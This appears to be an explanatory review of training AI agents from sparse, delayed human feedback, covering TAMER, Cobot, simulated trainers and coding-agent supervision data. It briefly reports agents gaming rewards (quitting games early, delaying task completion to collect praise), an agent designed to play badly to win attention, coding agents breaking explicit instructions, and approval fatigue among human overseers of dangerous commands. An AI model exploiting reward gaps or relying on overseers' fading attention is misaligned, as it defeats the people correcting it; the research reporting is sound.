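# Training AI agents with limited human attention, and when simulated trainers can replace people

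## What is training by human feedback, and where does attention run short?

Training by human feedback is a machine learning method in which a person, the trainer, watches a program, the agent, attempt a task and reacts to what it does. The agent changes its behaviour to earn better reactions. It may control a robot arm or a video game character, or it may be a language model that writes software. The trainer may press a button for "good" or "bad", choose the better of two video clips, take over the controls, or explain in words what went wrong.

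Training by human feedback grew out of reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns by trial and error from a numerical score. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, 2023) traces the method from early work, some from 2001, in which agents learned directly from people's rewards. Two groups independently introduced learning from comparisons in 2011, and the approach later became a standard part of training large language models.

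### States, actions and rewards

Suppose a robot arm sorts cups by colour into a red bin on its left and a blue bin on its right. At each step, the robot observes a state (the colour of the cup, the position of the arm, and whether the gripper is holding anything) and chooses an action (grasp, move left, move right or release). The action leads to a new state and a reward, a number that scores the step. A programmer might set the reward to 1 when a cup drops into the matching bin and to 0 for every other step. Researchers call this set-up a Markov decision process, which means that the next state depends only on the present state and action.

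The robot's policy is its rule for choosing an action in each state. Learning means changing the policy to collect more reward over time, and later rewards usually count for less. With a discount factor γ between 0 and 1, the total is r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, where r₀ is the reward for the present step. For example, if a red cup stands on the table and the robot earns 0 for grasping, 0 for moving left and 1 for releasing, the discounted total is 0.81 when γ is 0.9.

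The action value, Q(s,a), is the total future reward that the agent can expect if it takes action a in state s and then follows its policy. Suppose the robot already holds the red cup and always drops it in the bin it reaches, which ends the trial. Moving left is worth 0.9, because the reward of 1 comes one step later, and moving right is worth 0. A beginner that picks left or right at random can expect 0.45 on average, which is the value of the state, V(s). The advantage of an action is Q(s,a) − V(s), so it is +0.45 for moving left and −0.45 for moving right. Once the robot has learned always to move left, V(s) rises to 0.9 and the advantage of moving left falls to zero, although its action value is still 0.9. An agent that treats a trainer's "good" as an action value will therefore learn something different from one that treats it as an advantage.

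The coded reward in this example gives a robot that flings cups into the correct bin the same score as one that sets them down gently. Agents exploit such gaps. Kaufmann and colleagues mention agents that collected intermediate points without reaching the goal, and others that quit a game early to avoid losing points. A person watching the robot can object to the flinging without having foreseen it.

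The trainer also doesn't need to be good at the task. *Recent Advances in Leveraging Human Guidance for Sequential Decision-Making Tasks* (Zhang, Torabi and colleagues, 2021) compares the trainer to a sports coach, whose comments help athletes with skills the coach could not perform at their level. Human feedback can speed up learning even when a usable coded reward exists.

### The forms of human input

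| Form | What the trainer does | With the cup robot | What the agent must still work out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluative feedback | Marks a recent action as good or bad | Presses "bad" as a red cup moves right | Which action the mark refers to, and what would have been better |
| Rating | Scores an action or a longer stretch on a scale | Gives one sorted cup 2 out of 5 | Which step lost the points, and how strict this trainer is |
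| Preference | Picks the better of two behaviours | Chooses the clip with the gentler grip | How much better it is, and why |
| Intervention | Takes control and acts in the agent's place | Steers the arm to the left | Whether the trainer's own actions are the best ones |
| Correction in words | Describes the error or the remedy | "Red cups go on the left" | What the words mean for particular states and actions |

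A rating is a graded form of evaluative feedback. *Mapping out the Space of Human Feedback for Reinforcement Learning* (Metz, Lindner and colleagues, 2024) sorts human input by whether the person intends to evaluate, instruct or describe. A person can do all three in words. The owner of a household robot might complain about how it cleaned a table, ask it to use a different cleaning product, or set a rule for every wooden surface in the house.

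Richer feedback usually takes the trainer more work, and *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) lists this trade-off among the method's fundamental limitations. Preferences between two clips take relatively little work. Kaufmann and colleagues find them generally easier to give than ratings, because the second clip supplies a standard to judge against, but each answer carries little information. Still, an agent can learn from a modest number of them. In *Leveraging Human Guidance for Deep Reinforcement Learning Tasks* (2019), Zhang, Torabi and colleagues describe a 2017 experiment in which people compared clips one or two seconds long and the agent needed feedback on as little as 1% of its actions.

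Written feedback takes more time than stating a preference, though perhaps less than one would expect. According to *RLHF Deciphered* (2024), people who judged the output of language models took about three times as long to write a comment as to state a preference, and the comment was far more detailed. Turning free text into something an agent can learn from is the harder problem. *CueLearner* (2025) proposes a compromise in which the trainer picks from a short menu of cues that indicate how to improve an action, without having to know the best action.

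Richer signals can reduce how many signals a teacher has to give. In *Interactively shaping robot behaviour with unlabeled human instructions* (2019), a teacher who gave only evaluative feedback needed up to 563 signals in a sorting task much like the one above. When the teacher also gave instructions, whose meaning nobody had programmed into the robot, the total fell to 159. In a maze, it fell from 568 to 227. These figures assume a teacher who never makes a mistake and never stays silent, so they are best read as the gain under ideal conditions.

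A trainer who intervenes decides both when to take over and what to do afterwards. *Q-OIL* (Teegavarapu, Poddar and colleagues, 2026) uses g for the probability that the trainer takes over, given the last few states and actions, and π_h for the trainer's policy once in control. If π is the agent's policy, the actions taken follow the mixture g·π_h + (1 − g)·π. The agent can learn from the takeover itself, as a sign that something was going wrong, or from the trainer's actions that follow, but it can't observe how its own attempt would have ended.

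### Delay, brevity and sparsity

A coded reward is software that returns a number immediately after every action, always on the same scale, for as long as training runs. Kaufmann and colleagues give three reasons why a person usually cannot replace it: supplying rewards often enough takes effort, the agent would lose time waiting for each one, and giving consistent numbers is difficult.

Early experiments tended to overlook this. In *DQN-TAMER*, Arakawa, Kobayashi and colleagues (2018) combined a coded reward with TAMER, an algorithm that learns to predict the trainer's reactions. They noted that some earlier studies had assumed that trainers give precise numbers, without delay, at every step and indefinitely, none of which is true of real trainers.

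Delay is the time between an action and the trainer's reaction to it. The trainer has to see what happened, judge it and press a key while the robot keeps acting. If the robot acts ten times a second and the reaction takes half a second, a "bad" meant for a clumsy grasp may arrive during a good move to the left. Deciding which earlier action a signal refers to is the problem of credit assignment. The delay changes with the trainer's concentration and the complexity of the scene, so counting back a fixed number of steps does not solve the problem.

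Brevity means that each signal carries little information. A "good" or "bad" button carries at most one bit, the answer to one yes-or-no question. If the cup robot moves right and the trainer presses "bad", that rules out one of its four actions and leaves three. Naming one of the four actions carries up to two bits, and a sentence can carry many more. Researchers accept brief signals partly by choice. Arakawa and colleagues point out that almost anyone can tell good from bad, whereas fine-grained scores require a trainer who understands the task well and can judge it in numbers.

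Sparsity is the shortage of signals that results when the trainer stays silent after most actions or leaves before the agent has finished learning. The feedback rate is the share of the agent's actions that receive any feedback, so a trainer who reacts to one action in twenty has a feedback rate of 5%. If the trainer leaves early, the agent gets no feedback on the new mistakes it makes late in training, some of which even a mostly silent trainer might have caught.

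People give current AI agents similarly little input when they use them. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) covers about 400,000 sessions with Claude Code, a language-model agent that writes and runs software. A typical session had about four turns, and each user message set off around ten actions on average, sometimes more than a hundred. Expert users got about twelve actions per message and novices about five. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* reports that new users automatically approve every action in about 20% of sessions, and that experienced users give the agent even more freedom. Users send these messages to direct work, not to train the agent, so the figures show how people ration attention but not how fast an agent would learn from it.

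An agent can also query the trainer, that is, request their attention or judgement, but this changes what the reply means. Metz and colleagues observe that people who volunteer feedback choose when to give it, so an unprompted "bad" may signal a stronger reaction than the same answer to a routine question. Coroiu, Vogt and colleagues (2026), in *A Scoping Review and Experimental Study on Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, tested the difference in virtual reality, where participants judged how a robot moved around them. The feedback participants volunteered was a better reflection of how safe they felt than the feedback the system requested. This was one experiment on one kind of judgement, but it suggests that requesting feedback can lower its quality as well as take up the trainer's time.

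### Why programs stand in for trainers

Measuring these effects takes many training runs. The same algorithm can do well or badly depending on its random seed, the number that determines its random choices, so Arakawa and colleagues averaged 30 runs for each result. They compared four algorithms, three of which used feedback, on two tasks. Each setting of delay and feedback rate therefore required 180 runs with a trainer. Because the study was meant to vary these settings, they wrote a program to act as the trainer.

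Such a program is a simulated trainer. Many are oracles, which take the right answer from the task's true reward or from a policy that already solves the task. Bignold, Cruz and colleagues (2021), in *An Evaluation Methodology for Interactive Reinforcement Learning with Simulated Users*, set out the case for using simulated trainers. Using people takes money and time, and people differ in knowledge, speed and teaching style. They also change during the experiment. A participant who has already trained one agent knows the task better, or is bored with it, when training the next, which spoils the comparison between the two agents. An experimenter can reset a program after every run and change its accuracy while holding everything else fixed. *User Simulation in the Era of Generative AI* (2025) likewise argues for simulating the users of interactive systems in general because control makes experiments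 reproducible.

Studies with real people are correspondingly small. Coroiu and colleagues reviewed 20 publications from 2020 to 2025 in which people trained robots, and most of the experiments were pilots with fewer than 25 participants. The few larger ones did not recruit the kind of people who would eventually work with the robots. Teegavarapu and colleagues had eight participants and 24 training runs for their analysis of how people intervene.

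Results obtained with a program acting as the trainer may not hold for people. In *Improving Reinforcement Learning with Human Assistance*, Taylor, Nissen and colleagues (2021) grant that a program can generate unlimited data and achieve statistical significance, but they consider it unclear when the findings carry over to people. They include some of their own earlier studies in this criticism. *A Survey on Interactive Reinforcement Learning* (2021) reports that results with simulated oracles have differed from results with human users.

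The simulated trainer in *DQN-TAMER*'s maze answered "good" whenever the agent reduced its distance to the goal, counted in squares along the grid, and "bad" otherwise. In a maze with walls, the correct route can lead away from the goal for a few steps. The simulated trainer would answer "bad" to those steps, while a person who sees the whole maze would approve of them. *Towards Interactive Reinforcement Learning with Intrinsic Feedback* (2021) raises a broader objection to this kind of trainer. Unlike a distance rule, people lean towards praise, judge an action in light of how well the agent has been doing, and change their standards as training goes on.

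A further difficulty, which Bignold and colleagues acknowledge, is that a simulated trainer needs an existing solution to the task, or at least relevant knowledge of it. Researchers can therefore use simulated trainers to test their algorithms only on problems where they already have the answer, but human feedback is most useful where nobody can write the answer down.

A simulated trainer can be useful even if it behaves unlike a person in many respects. It may still rank competing algorithms correctly, which may be all that matters to a researcher choosing between them. Ranking agreement measures how closely its ranking matches the one obtained with real trainers. Teegavarapu and colleagues found that people tend to step in when the robot's progress has stalled for a while, whereas a common kind of simulated trainer reacts to a single poor action. Only a comparison with real trainers can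 show whether a mismatch like that changes the ranking.

The first question is how delay, brevity and sparsity in human feedback affect an agent's learning, and how far better algorithms or well-timed queries can make up for them. The second is when a simulated trainer leads to the same conclusions as real people would.

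## How do people give feedback when they train an agent?

In an early study, people trained an agent over several months in LambdaMOO, an online community whose members talked and acted in text. Charles Isbell and colleagues, who first published the work in 2001, placed a program called Cobot in the Living Room, a public chat room. Every few minutes, Cobot chose one of nine actions, such as raising a topic, introducing two users, starting a word game or staying silent. Anyone could type a command to reward or punish it, or give a weaker signal with a "hug" or a "spank". Cobot applied any feedback it received before its next action to the action it had just taken.

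Over five months Cobot took 63,123 of these actions, and 254 users sent it 3,171 rewards and punishments, a feedback rate of about 5%. A few people did much of the training. 218 users gave 20 rewards and punishments or fewer, while 15 gave 50 or more. For most users Cobot learned very little, and its policy stayed close to random choice. The most active trainer, User M, gave 594 and clearly preferred "roll calls", a word game in which people chime in to agree with a statement. Cobot learned to choose roll calls for User M with a probability of 0.99.

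User M nevertheless gave less and less feedback as the policy improved. Cobot's average reward fell over the five months, which in ordinary reinforcement learning would suggest that the agent was getting worse. Isbell and colleagues suggest that people grew bored with actions they had enjoyed at first, and that satisfied people saw no need to keep saying so.

### Praise, guidance and the kitchen robot

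In *Reinforcement Learning with Human Teachers*, Thomaz, Hoffman and Breazeal (2006) asked 18 people to teach Sophie, a simulated robot in a video game, to bake a cake. Sophie had to put flour and eggs in a bowl, stir them, pour the batter into a tray and put the tray in the oven. Participants could drag the mouse up or down at any moment, without pausing the robot, to send a reward between −1 and 1. They could click on an object first to mark the reward as being about that object, but Sophie's learning algorithm ignored the click and treated every reward as a comment on the latest step. The researchers expected feedback to decline during the study, partly because of Cobot. All but one participant taught the task successfully.

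On average, 69.8% of a participant's rewards were positive. Most participants already favoured praise in the first quarter of training, when Sophie was still doing badly, so the robot's progress doesn't explain the preference. Some said in interviews that they thought it would learn better from encouragement. Thomaz and colleagues also suggest that people gave up on punishment because Sophie showed no immediate reaction to it. Favouring praise can distort learning. *Human Engagement Providing Evaluative and Informative Advice for Interactive Reinforcement Learning* (2020) notes that an agent that also has a coded reward for the task can come to favour a generous trainer's praise over that reward.

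Participants also used rewards to tell Sophie what to do next, although the instructions described them only as feedback. The researchers looked at cases where Sophie faced the shelf and the participant praised an empty bowl or tray still sitting on it. No correct step had just involved that object, so the praise only made sense as a hint to pick it up. Fifteen of the 18 participants did this. If the hint arrives just after Sophie has put down the spoon by mistake, the algorithm raises the action value of putting down the spoon. These signals arrived before the action they were meant for, whereas the usual concern about timing is that signals arrive too late. An algorithm that only searches backwards in time will always misplace them.

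Participants gave an average of 0.77 rewards per action and, contrary to expectation, the ratio rose over the first three quarters of training. They explained that they had gradually realised their feedback was working, even though Sophie's improvement showed only when it restarted the task after a failure. Their circumstances probably matter too, since they had one job and earned between $5 and $10 depending on how much of the cake Sophie could bake alone, while Cobot's trainers were unpaid and in the middle of conversations with other people.

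### Two attempts to change the trainer's behaviour

*How humans teach agents* (Knox, Glass and colleagues, 2012) describes two experiments on whether the trainer's role or the agent's behaviour affects how much feedback people give. Both used Tetris and a TAMER agent, which placed each falling piece where it predicted the trainer would react best. While the agent placed a piece, the trainer could judge the previous placement by pressing one key for "good" or another for "bad", up to four times for emphasis. The slow pace largely removed the problem of credit assignment, which is working out which action the feedback refers to. To measure learning, the researchers froze the policy after every 80 pieces and had it play 20 games.

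In the first experiment, 27 students knew that they were teaching the agent, and 30 believed that they were critiquing a recording. Over 720 pieces, the groups did not differ significantly in how often they gave feedback or in how well their agents played. These results supported neither of the researchers' guesses. The more common guess was that teachers would make less effort once the agent played reasonably well, in which case it might help to deceive trainers about their role. The other was that teachers would be more attentive.

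A non-significant difference may only mean that the sample was too small, so the researchers also calculated Bayes factors, which compare how well the data fit "no difference" and "some difference". The factors favoured no difference, at 4.67 for feedback rate and 4.28 for performance. If the two possibilities were equally likely beforehand, "no difference" is now more than four times as likely as "some difference". Researchers commonly treat a factor above 3 as substantial evidence. Knowing that they are teaching does not seem to make people teach worse.

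The wording of the instructions seems to have mattered more. In the first experiment, participants were told to press a key if the agent had made a good or bad move. In the second, they were told to do so if they felt it was necessary, and even trainers whose agent worked the same way as in the first experiment gave feedback less often. Feedback rates measured in a laboratory therefore partly reflect how the experimenter worded the instructions.

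The second experiment tested whether an agent could win back a trainer's attention by playing badly. The agent kept a running estimate, a/b, of how often the trainer had reacted. After each piece, it multiplied both numbers by 0.2, added 1 to b, and added 1 to a if the trainer had reacted. After a long run of reactions, the estimate is close to 1. A single silence cuts it to about 0.2, and a second cuts it to about 0.04. The agent then chose at random among five placements, ranging from its best-rated to its worst-rated, and was more likely to choose a bad one when the estimate was lower.

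Thirty trainers trained this reactive agent, and 19 trained a greedy agent, which always chose the placement it rated best. Another 30 trained a "yoked" agent, which followed the estimate from another trainer's session, so the timing of its bad play was unrelated to its own trainer's silences. The yoked group separates the effect of bad play in general from the effect of bad play in response to silence.

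| | All trainers | Successful trainers only |
|---|---|---|
| Group sizes (greedy, reactive, yoked) | 19, 30, 30 | 16, 10, 10 |
| Feedback rate | No significant differences | Higher with the reactive agent than with the greedy one, but only marginally significant (p < 0.1) |
| Quality of learned play | Greedy agents better than reactive (p = 0.015) and yoked agents (p = 0.024) | No significant differences |

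Knox and colleagues had a sensible reason for the second analysis. Many agents never learned to play, and an agent that always plays badly can't get noticeably worse when its trainer stops giving feedback. The researchers therefore ignored the start of training and kept only trainers whose agents consistently cleared more than 10 lines per game. But this left only 10 people with the reactive agent, selected by how well training had gone. The conclusion that bad play increases feedback comes from this small group. The finding that bad play harms learning comes from the full sample, in which feedback did not rise significantly. Later summaries have combined the two findings, saying that agents attracted more feedback and learned less from it, but the experiment did not show both effects in any one group.

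### Why more feedback need not mean better learning

Li, Hung and colleagues (2013), in *Using Informative Behavior to Increase Engagement in the TAMER Framework*, tried a gentler way of holding the trainer's attention. They let 51 volunteers train an agent online in the same kind of Tetris game, as often as they liked, for a week. For 19 of them, a bar graph above the game showed the agent's uncertainty about each placement. For another 16, the graph showed how many lines the agent had cleared in each game. The remaining 16 had no graph.

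Trainers who saw a graph of the agent's uncertainty pressed the feedback keys 390% more often in total than those without a graph, and trainers who saw a graph of its performance pressed them 165% more often. Both increases were significant. In tests after training, agents in the performance group averaged 1,242 lines cleared per game, against 926 in the group without a graph and 645 in the uncertainty group, which had given the most feedback. However, neither difference from the group without a graph was significant (p = 0.27 and p = 0.24), so the abstract's statement that showing performance improved learning is too strong. The study does show that a large increase in feedback brought no detectable benefit.

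The two groups that saw a graph also reached their totals in different ways. The performance group trained for more than six times as many time steps as the group without a graph (565% more) but gave less than three times as much feedback, so its trainers pressed a key only about 40% as often per piece. The uncertainty group trained for 274% more steps than the group without a graph and pressed a key somewhat more often per piece. If the performance graph did help, it helped by keeping people in the session longer.

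Li and colleagues explain the pattern with a management maxim, "you get what you measure". Their uncertainty score was a weighted average of the distances between the current board and the three most similar boards that had already received feedback. Any key press lowered the score, even a wrong one, so a trainer could shrink the bar without teaching the agent anything useful. The uncertainty group spread its feedback over a wider range of boards, including many with a tall heap in the middle, which a good player would avoid. Trainers in that group who gave more focused feedback had better agents.

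Knox and colleagues had suspected something similar. An agent that often plays badly collects many judgements of bad moves. These help it tell a poor move from a terrible one, but it needs to tell the best move from the second best. In the cup-sorting example, a hundred "bad" signals for moving towards the wrong bin don't help the robot learn whether to set the cup down or fling it. The extra judgements may even have harmed the Tetris agent. It predicted reactions with a weighted sum of 46 features of the board, and a model that simple can't fit every situation, so fitting bad moves better can make it less accurate on good ones.

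Alternatively, they suggest that frustrated trainers may have given worse judgements. To test this, they propose keeping the moves each agent saw, replacing the trainers' marks with those of one fixed rule, and training again. If the agents that played badly still learn less, the cause is the choice of moves, and if they catch up, it is the trainers' judgements.

Results from robot tasks are similarly mixed. *Quantifying the Effect of Feedback Frequency in Interactive Reinforcement Learning* (2022) describes earlier studies that support giving more feedback, others that find the gain too small to justify it, and one in which very frequent advice delayed the start of learning. That last study raises the possibility that too much yes-or-no advice can slow an agent down even if all of it is correct.

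### Why feedback tapers off

Feedback often declines during training, as it did with Cobot. In *Facial Feedback for Reinforcement Learning* (2020), which compared four versions of a TAMER training session, feedback increased at first and then fell steeply in every version. This pattern might explain why feedback rose with Sophie, the kitchen robot, but fell with Cobot. Sophie's trainers stopped when they felt they had done enough, and the published increase covers only the first three quarters of their sessions, so the results may show the early increase without most of the later decline.

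Trainers may go quiet because they are tired or because they are satisfied with the agent, as User M seems to have been. Their standards may also change, so that an action they called "good" when the agent was a beginner gets no response once they expect the agent to get it right. *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (2017) found direct evidence that people judge the same action differently depending on how the agent behaved before.

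An agent can take a trainer's silence as mild approval if the trainer is satisfied, but not if the trainer is tired, because a tired trainer leaves mistakes unmarked as well as successes. Letting a well-trained agent start making mistakes again could distinguish the two, since a satisfied trainer should resume giving feedback and a tired one should not. The second Tetris experiment came close to this test. Successful trainers gave slightly more feedback with the reactive agent, which fits satisfaction, but the evidence is too weak to settle the question.

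Evidence of waning attention is stronger for people who supervise coding agents. Claude Code can ask its user for permission before it runs a command. For a study in Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), an outside research company recruited 1,053 paid testers. Partway through each session, it replaced one permission request with a request to run a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused. The share who refused was about 17% early in a session and about 5% among testers who had answered 50 or more requests.

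People who are satisfied with an agent have good reason to stop praising it, but not to approve a destructive command. The decline therefore suggests that the testers were paying less attention. They were not necessarily tired, since someone who has seen fifty harmless requests may have stopped expecting a harmful one. The testers also risked less than developers do, because they worked in a test environment and not on their own code. The company published the result to support its decision to replace most permission requests with an automatic check.

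Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, reached a compatible conclusion from 18 interviews and a survey of 115 software practitioners. How closely people examined a request depended on the importance of the task, time pressure and their trust in the agent. The researchers warn designers not to treat repeated approval as a stable preference, because it may reflect fatigue. An agent that learned from every approval as if it meant "good" would make this mistake.

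### How often people approve, interrupt and correct coding agents

Anthropic reports that people approve 97% of Claude Code's permission requests in ordinary use. That figure alone is weak evidence that people are careless, since most commands are harmless. But users reject 39% of the agent's plans for a whole piece of work. A plan gives them more to disagree with, and they see far fewer plans than permission requests.

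Users interrupt an agent more often as they gain experience with it. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) counted how often people stopped Claude Code in the middle of a turn, which is the work that follows one user message. People with around 10 sessions of experience interrupted 5% of turns, and more experienced users interrupted about 9%. Automatic approval of every action also became more common with experience, rising from 20% of new users' sessions to more than 40%. Anthropic interprets these changes as a shift from checking each step in advance to watching and stepping in when necessary. Experienced users may also take on harder tasks, which would need more interruptions anyway.

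In the same study, Claude sorted 500,000 interruptions by their likely reason. In 32% of them the user supplied missing technical context or a correction, and in 17% the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. In about 5%, users had changed their minds about what they wanted. The researchers could not read the sessions for privacy reasons, so these shares depend on Claude's judgement. Among Anthropic's staff, interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session between August and December 2025, while the agent's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled. This resembles User M's declining feedback to Cobot, and it suggests that people give a capable agent less feedback partly because it needs less.

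Counting interruptions understates how often people object, because most objections come after the agent has finished. For *SWE-chat*, Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues (2026) collected almost 18,000 sessions from open-source developers who had agreed to publish their logs. They compared several language models with human labels, then used one to label each user message as a correction, a rejection, a report of failure or none of these. In the Claude Code sessions, users interrupted 4.5% of turns and pushed back after about 46%. The combined share, about half of all turns, hardly varied with how much of the code the agent wrote.

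The dataset has nearly nine tool calls, such as file edits and commands, for every user message, so objections in half of all turns amount to roughly one per 17 actions. Cobot received feedback at a similar rate. The developers who share such logs are early adopters, and other users may object more or less often.

For *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*, Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026) used a language model to extract 16,118 episodes of developer pushback from 20,574 sessions, some of them from SWE-chat. In 38% of the episodes the agent had broken an explicit instruction, and in 27% it had misread what the developer wanted. Only 9% of episodes had a resolution visible in the logs, and 91% of those required an explicit correction from the user. The 91% figure is high partly because the method counts only episodes in which the developer objected, which excludes mistakes the agent caught by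 itself.

Some objections concern wishes the user never stated. In *Modeling Distinct Human Interaction in Web Agents* (2026), people took over from a web-browsing agent when it made an error or got stuck, but also when its choices revealed a preference they had left out. Someone who asks for toothpaste may not think to name a brand until the agent picks the wrong one. The agent then learns something new about the task from the correction, but little about how well it followed the original request.

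Much disapproval never reaches the agent. Tang and colleagues exclude cases in which a developer silently rejects the output or edits the code directly, because chat logs don't show them. Baumann and colleagues could see some of these cases by comparing the agent's code with what developers finally saved to their projects. Only 59% of the agent's code survived, and developers left out most of the rest.

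## Which action does a late signal refer to?

How far a fast agent has moved on before a trainer's signal arrives depends partly on how quickly people can react. The shortest possible delay is the simple reaction time, the time a person takes to respond to a single event, such as a shape appearing on a screen. *Factors influencing the latency of simple reaction time* (Woods, Wyma and colleagues, 2015) reports that Francis Galton measured visual reaction times below 190 milliseconds in young people in the nineteenth century. Recent large studies have found longer times, partly because computers add delays. *Diurnal Variation in Visual Simple Reaction Time between and within Genders* cites earlier results of 231 to 397 milliseconds, and *Differential Functional Changes in Visual Performance during Acute Exposure to Microgravity Analogue* cites averages of 200 to 600 milliseconds.

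In these tests people only have to notice something. A trainer also has to decide whether it was good or bad, which takes longer. Distraction or tiredness also makes some reactions come much later than usual, but few come much sooner.

A simulated car that acts every 150 milliseconds has started one new action by the time the quickest trainer can respond, and four new actions after 600 milliseconds. Arakawa and colleagues found that an agent that ignores the delay in feedback can learn worse than it would with no feedback.

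### Learning to predict the trainer's judgement

TAMER, short for Training an Agent Manually via Evaluative Reinforcement, became the standard starting point for this problem. Knox and Stone (2008) first tried it on Tetris, where the agent placed less than one piece a second, so trainers had time to react to each placement. This first version handled delay only by waiting one turn for the trainer's reaction.

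The agent builds a model, Ĥ(s,a), of the feedback that the trainer would give for taking action a in state s. In Tetris, the model was a weighted sum of about twenty features describing how a placement would change the board, such as by raising a column or leaving a hole under a block. When the trainer reacts, the agent computes its error by subtracting the predicted feedback from the feedback it received. It then changes each weight by the product of the error, the feature's value and a small constant called the step size.

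Suppose a placement adds two holes and changes nothing else, and the weight for holes is −0.1. The model predicts feedback of −0.2. If the trainer presses "bad", which counts as −1, the error is −0.8. With a step size of 0.05, the weight changes by 0.05 × (−0.8) × 2 = −0.08, to −0.18. The model then predicts more negative feedback for any placement that adds holes, even on boards the trainer has never seen.

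This is supervised learning, in which a program fits a model to examples that a person has labelled. The agent predicts the feedback for each legal next placement and chooses the one with the highest prediction. It doesn't need to try placements at random, because a trainer who dislikes its choice can punish that choice until the agent predicts higher feedback for another. This works only if the trainer knows of a better placement.

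### Why TAMER ignores future reward

In ordinary reinforcement learning, a reward may depend on an action the agent took much earlier. For example, the cup-sorting robot's reward for releasing a cup depends on its earlier move to the correct bin. In a long task, the agent may have to spread credit over its whole history.

Knox and Stone argued that an attentive trainer removes this problem. Someone watching the robot carry a red cup to the left can see where it is going and press "good" at once. The trainer has already taken the later consequences into account, so the agent only has to look for the action being judged in the last moments before the signal. In *Training a Robot via Human Feedback*, Knox, Stone and Breazeal call such feedback "a trivially delayed, full judgment" of recent behaviour. A TAMER agent therefore maximises the approval it expects for its next action and ignores everything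 after that, which is equivalent to using a discount factor of 0.

The argument fails if the trainer judges only immediate results. *Convergence of a Human-in-the-Loop Policy-Gradient Algorithm With Eligibility Trace* (2021) points out that TAMER learns a bad policy when the trainer rewards each step and leaves the agent to add up future rewards. For example, a trainer who says "good" only when a cup lands in the right bin would teach the robot where to release the cup but not which way to carry it.

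An agent that counted future feedback would let trainers judge outcomes without approving every step. But people give more praise than punishment, so in a task that ends on success, such an agent may delay finishing to collect more praise. Knox and Stone (2014) reduced this problem by making simple tasks continue after the agent reached the goal. They reported the first algorithm to learn successfully from a trainer's rewards while giving substantial weight to future ones.

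### Dividing credit among recent actions

Mountain Car, a standard test problem, is too fast for the Tetris version of TAMER. A car starts between two steep hills and has to rock back and forth to build enough momentum to reach the top of one. It acts about every 150 milliseconds, so a trainer can't react to one action before the next begins. Knox and Stone (2009) handled this in *Interactively Shaping Agents via Human Reinforcement* by dividing each signal among several recent steps.

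Their method starts from a delay density, f(x), a curve that describes how likely each length of delay is. Number the steps backwards from the signal, so that step 1 is the newest, and let step i have begun tᵢ seconds before the signal, with t₀ = 0. The credit for step i is the area under the curve across that step:

cᵢ = ∫ f(x) dx, from x = tᵢ₋₁ to x = tᵢ

The credit for step i is the probability that the trainer meant that step. The credits add up to 1 because Knox and Stone assume that each signal refers to exactly one step.

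For Mountain Car they used a uniform density between 0.2 and 0.6 seconds, which treats every delay in that range as equally likely and rules out all others. They based the lower limit on a 1984 experiment in which people searched a display for a target. The density's height is 1 ÷ 0.4 = 2.5, so a step's credit is 2.5 times the number of seconds it overlaps the range. If the trainer presses a key exactly as one step ends and the next begins, the credits are as follows.

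| Step, newest first | Seconds before the key press | Overlap with 0.2–0.6 s | Credit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 to 0.15 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.15 to 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.25 |
| 3 | 0.30 to 0.45 | 0.15 | 0.375 |
| 4 | 0.45 to 0.60 | 0.15 | 0.375 |

A press halfway through a step would spread the credit over four steps and give nothing to the one in progress.

The agent then uses the credits to blend the steps into a single training example. If the model predicts feedback of 0.9, 0.2, 0.4 and 0 for the four steps, its prediction for the blend is 0.25 × 0.2 + 0.375 × 0.4 = 0.2. The newest step has a credit of 0, so its prediction of 0.9 doesn't affect the result. A "good" counts as 1, so the error is 0.8, and the agent adjusts its weights to reduce it.

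The agent can't tell from one key press which action the trainer meant. It can learn this from many presses if the surrounding actions vary, because the intended action keeps appearing before the presses while the others change. If two actions always occur together, the agent can't tell which one the trainer meant.

*Towards Interactive Reinforcement Learning with Intrinsic Feedback* describes a second way to use the same credits, which gives each step its own label. A single "good" would label the four steps 0, 0.25, 0.375 and 0.375. *Facial Feedback for Reinforcement Learning* explains that when several signals reach the same step, the agent adds their shares. Pressing "good" twice in quick succession therefore roughly doubles the labels.

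### What TAMER agents learned

Nine people, five with a background in artificial intelligence and four with none in computer science, trained Tetris agents. After two practice runs, each person trained the agent used in the results. By the third game, these agents cleared an average of 65.89 lines. The most comparable program, which learned without a trainer, needed 120 games to reach 50 lines.

Slower methods eventually cleared many more lines than TAMER. Policy search, which adjusts a whole policy according to the scores it earns, reached 348,895 lines after 5,000 games in one earlier study and 586,103 lines after 3,000 games in another. Most of TAMER's trainers had stopped giving feedback by the end of the fifth game because they thought the agent could not get any better. Knox and Stone suspected that the main limit was how the agent updated its weights. A computer can play thousands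 of games of Tetris with nobody watching, so TAMER's early lead matters more for agents such as robots, whose mistakes waste time or cause damage.

Knox and Stone's main test of learning from delayed feedback was Mountain Car. Nineteen people each trained three TAMER agents for 20 attempts, with the first agent as practice. Knox and Stone compared the other two agents with two versions of Sarsa(λ), a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. They tuned the first version to learn quickly over three attempts and the second for total reward over 20. On average, the TAMER agents beat the first version throughout. They beat the second for the first five attempts and roughly matched it afterwards.

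Agents taught by the five best trainers beat both versions of Sarsa(λ), while those taught by the five worst did somewhat worse than the version tuned for 20 attempts. The four trainers without a computer science background did at least as well as the other fifteen. People can therefore train a fast agent with TAMER, but it is unclear how much the delay density helped, because Knox and Stone did not run the same agents without it.

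### Deep TAMER

A weighted sum of chosen features is unsuited to raw images. *Deep TAMER* (Warnell, Waytowich and colleagues, 2017) replaced the sum with a neural network and tested the network on the Atari game Bowling. The agent received the two latest screen images, which together contained 51,200 numbers. Learning from so many numbers would have taken far more feedback than one person could give, so the researchers first trained part of the network to compress the images to 100 numbers, which required no feedback. Only the small remaining part had to learn from the trainer.

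Deep TAMER calculates the probability that a signal refers to an action with the same integral as before, but uses it as a weight, w, in the loss, which is the quantity that training reduces:

loss = w × [Ĥ(s,a) − h]²

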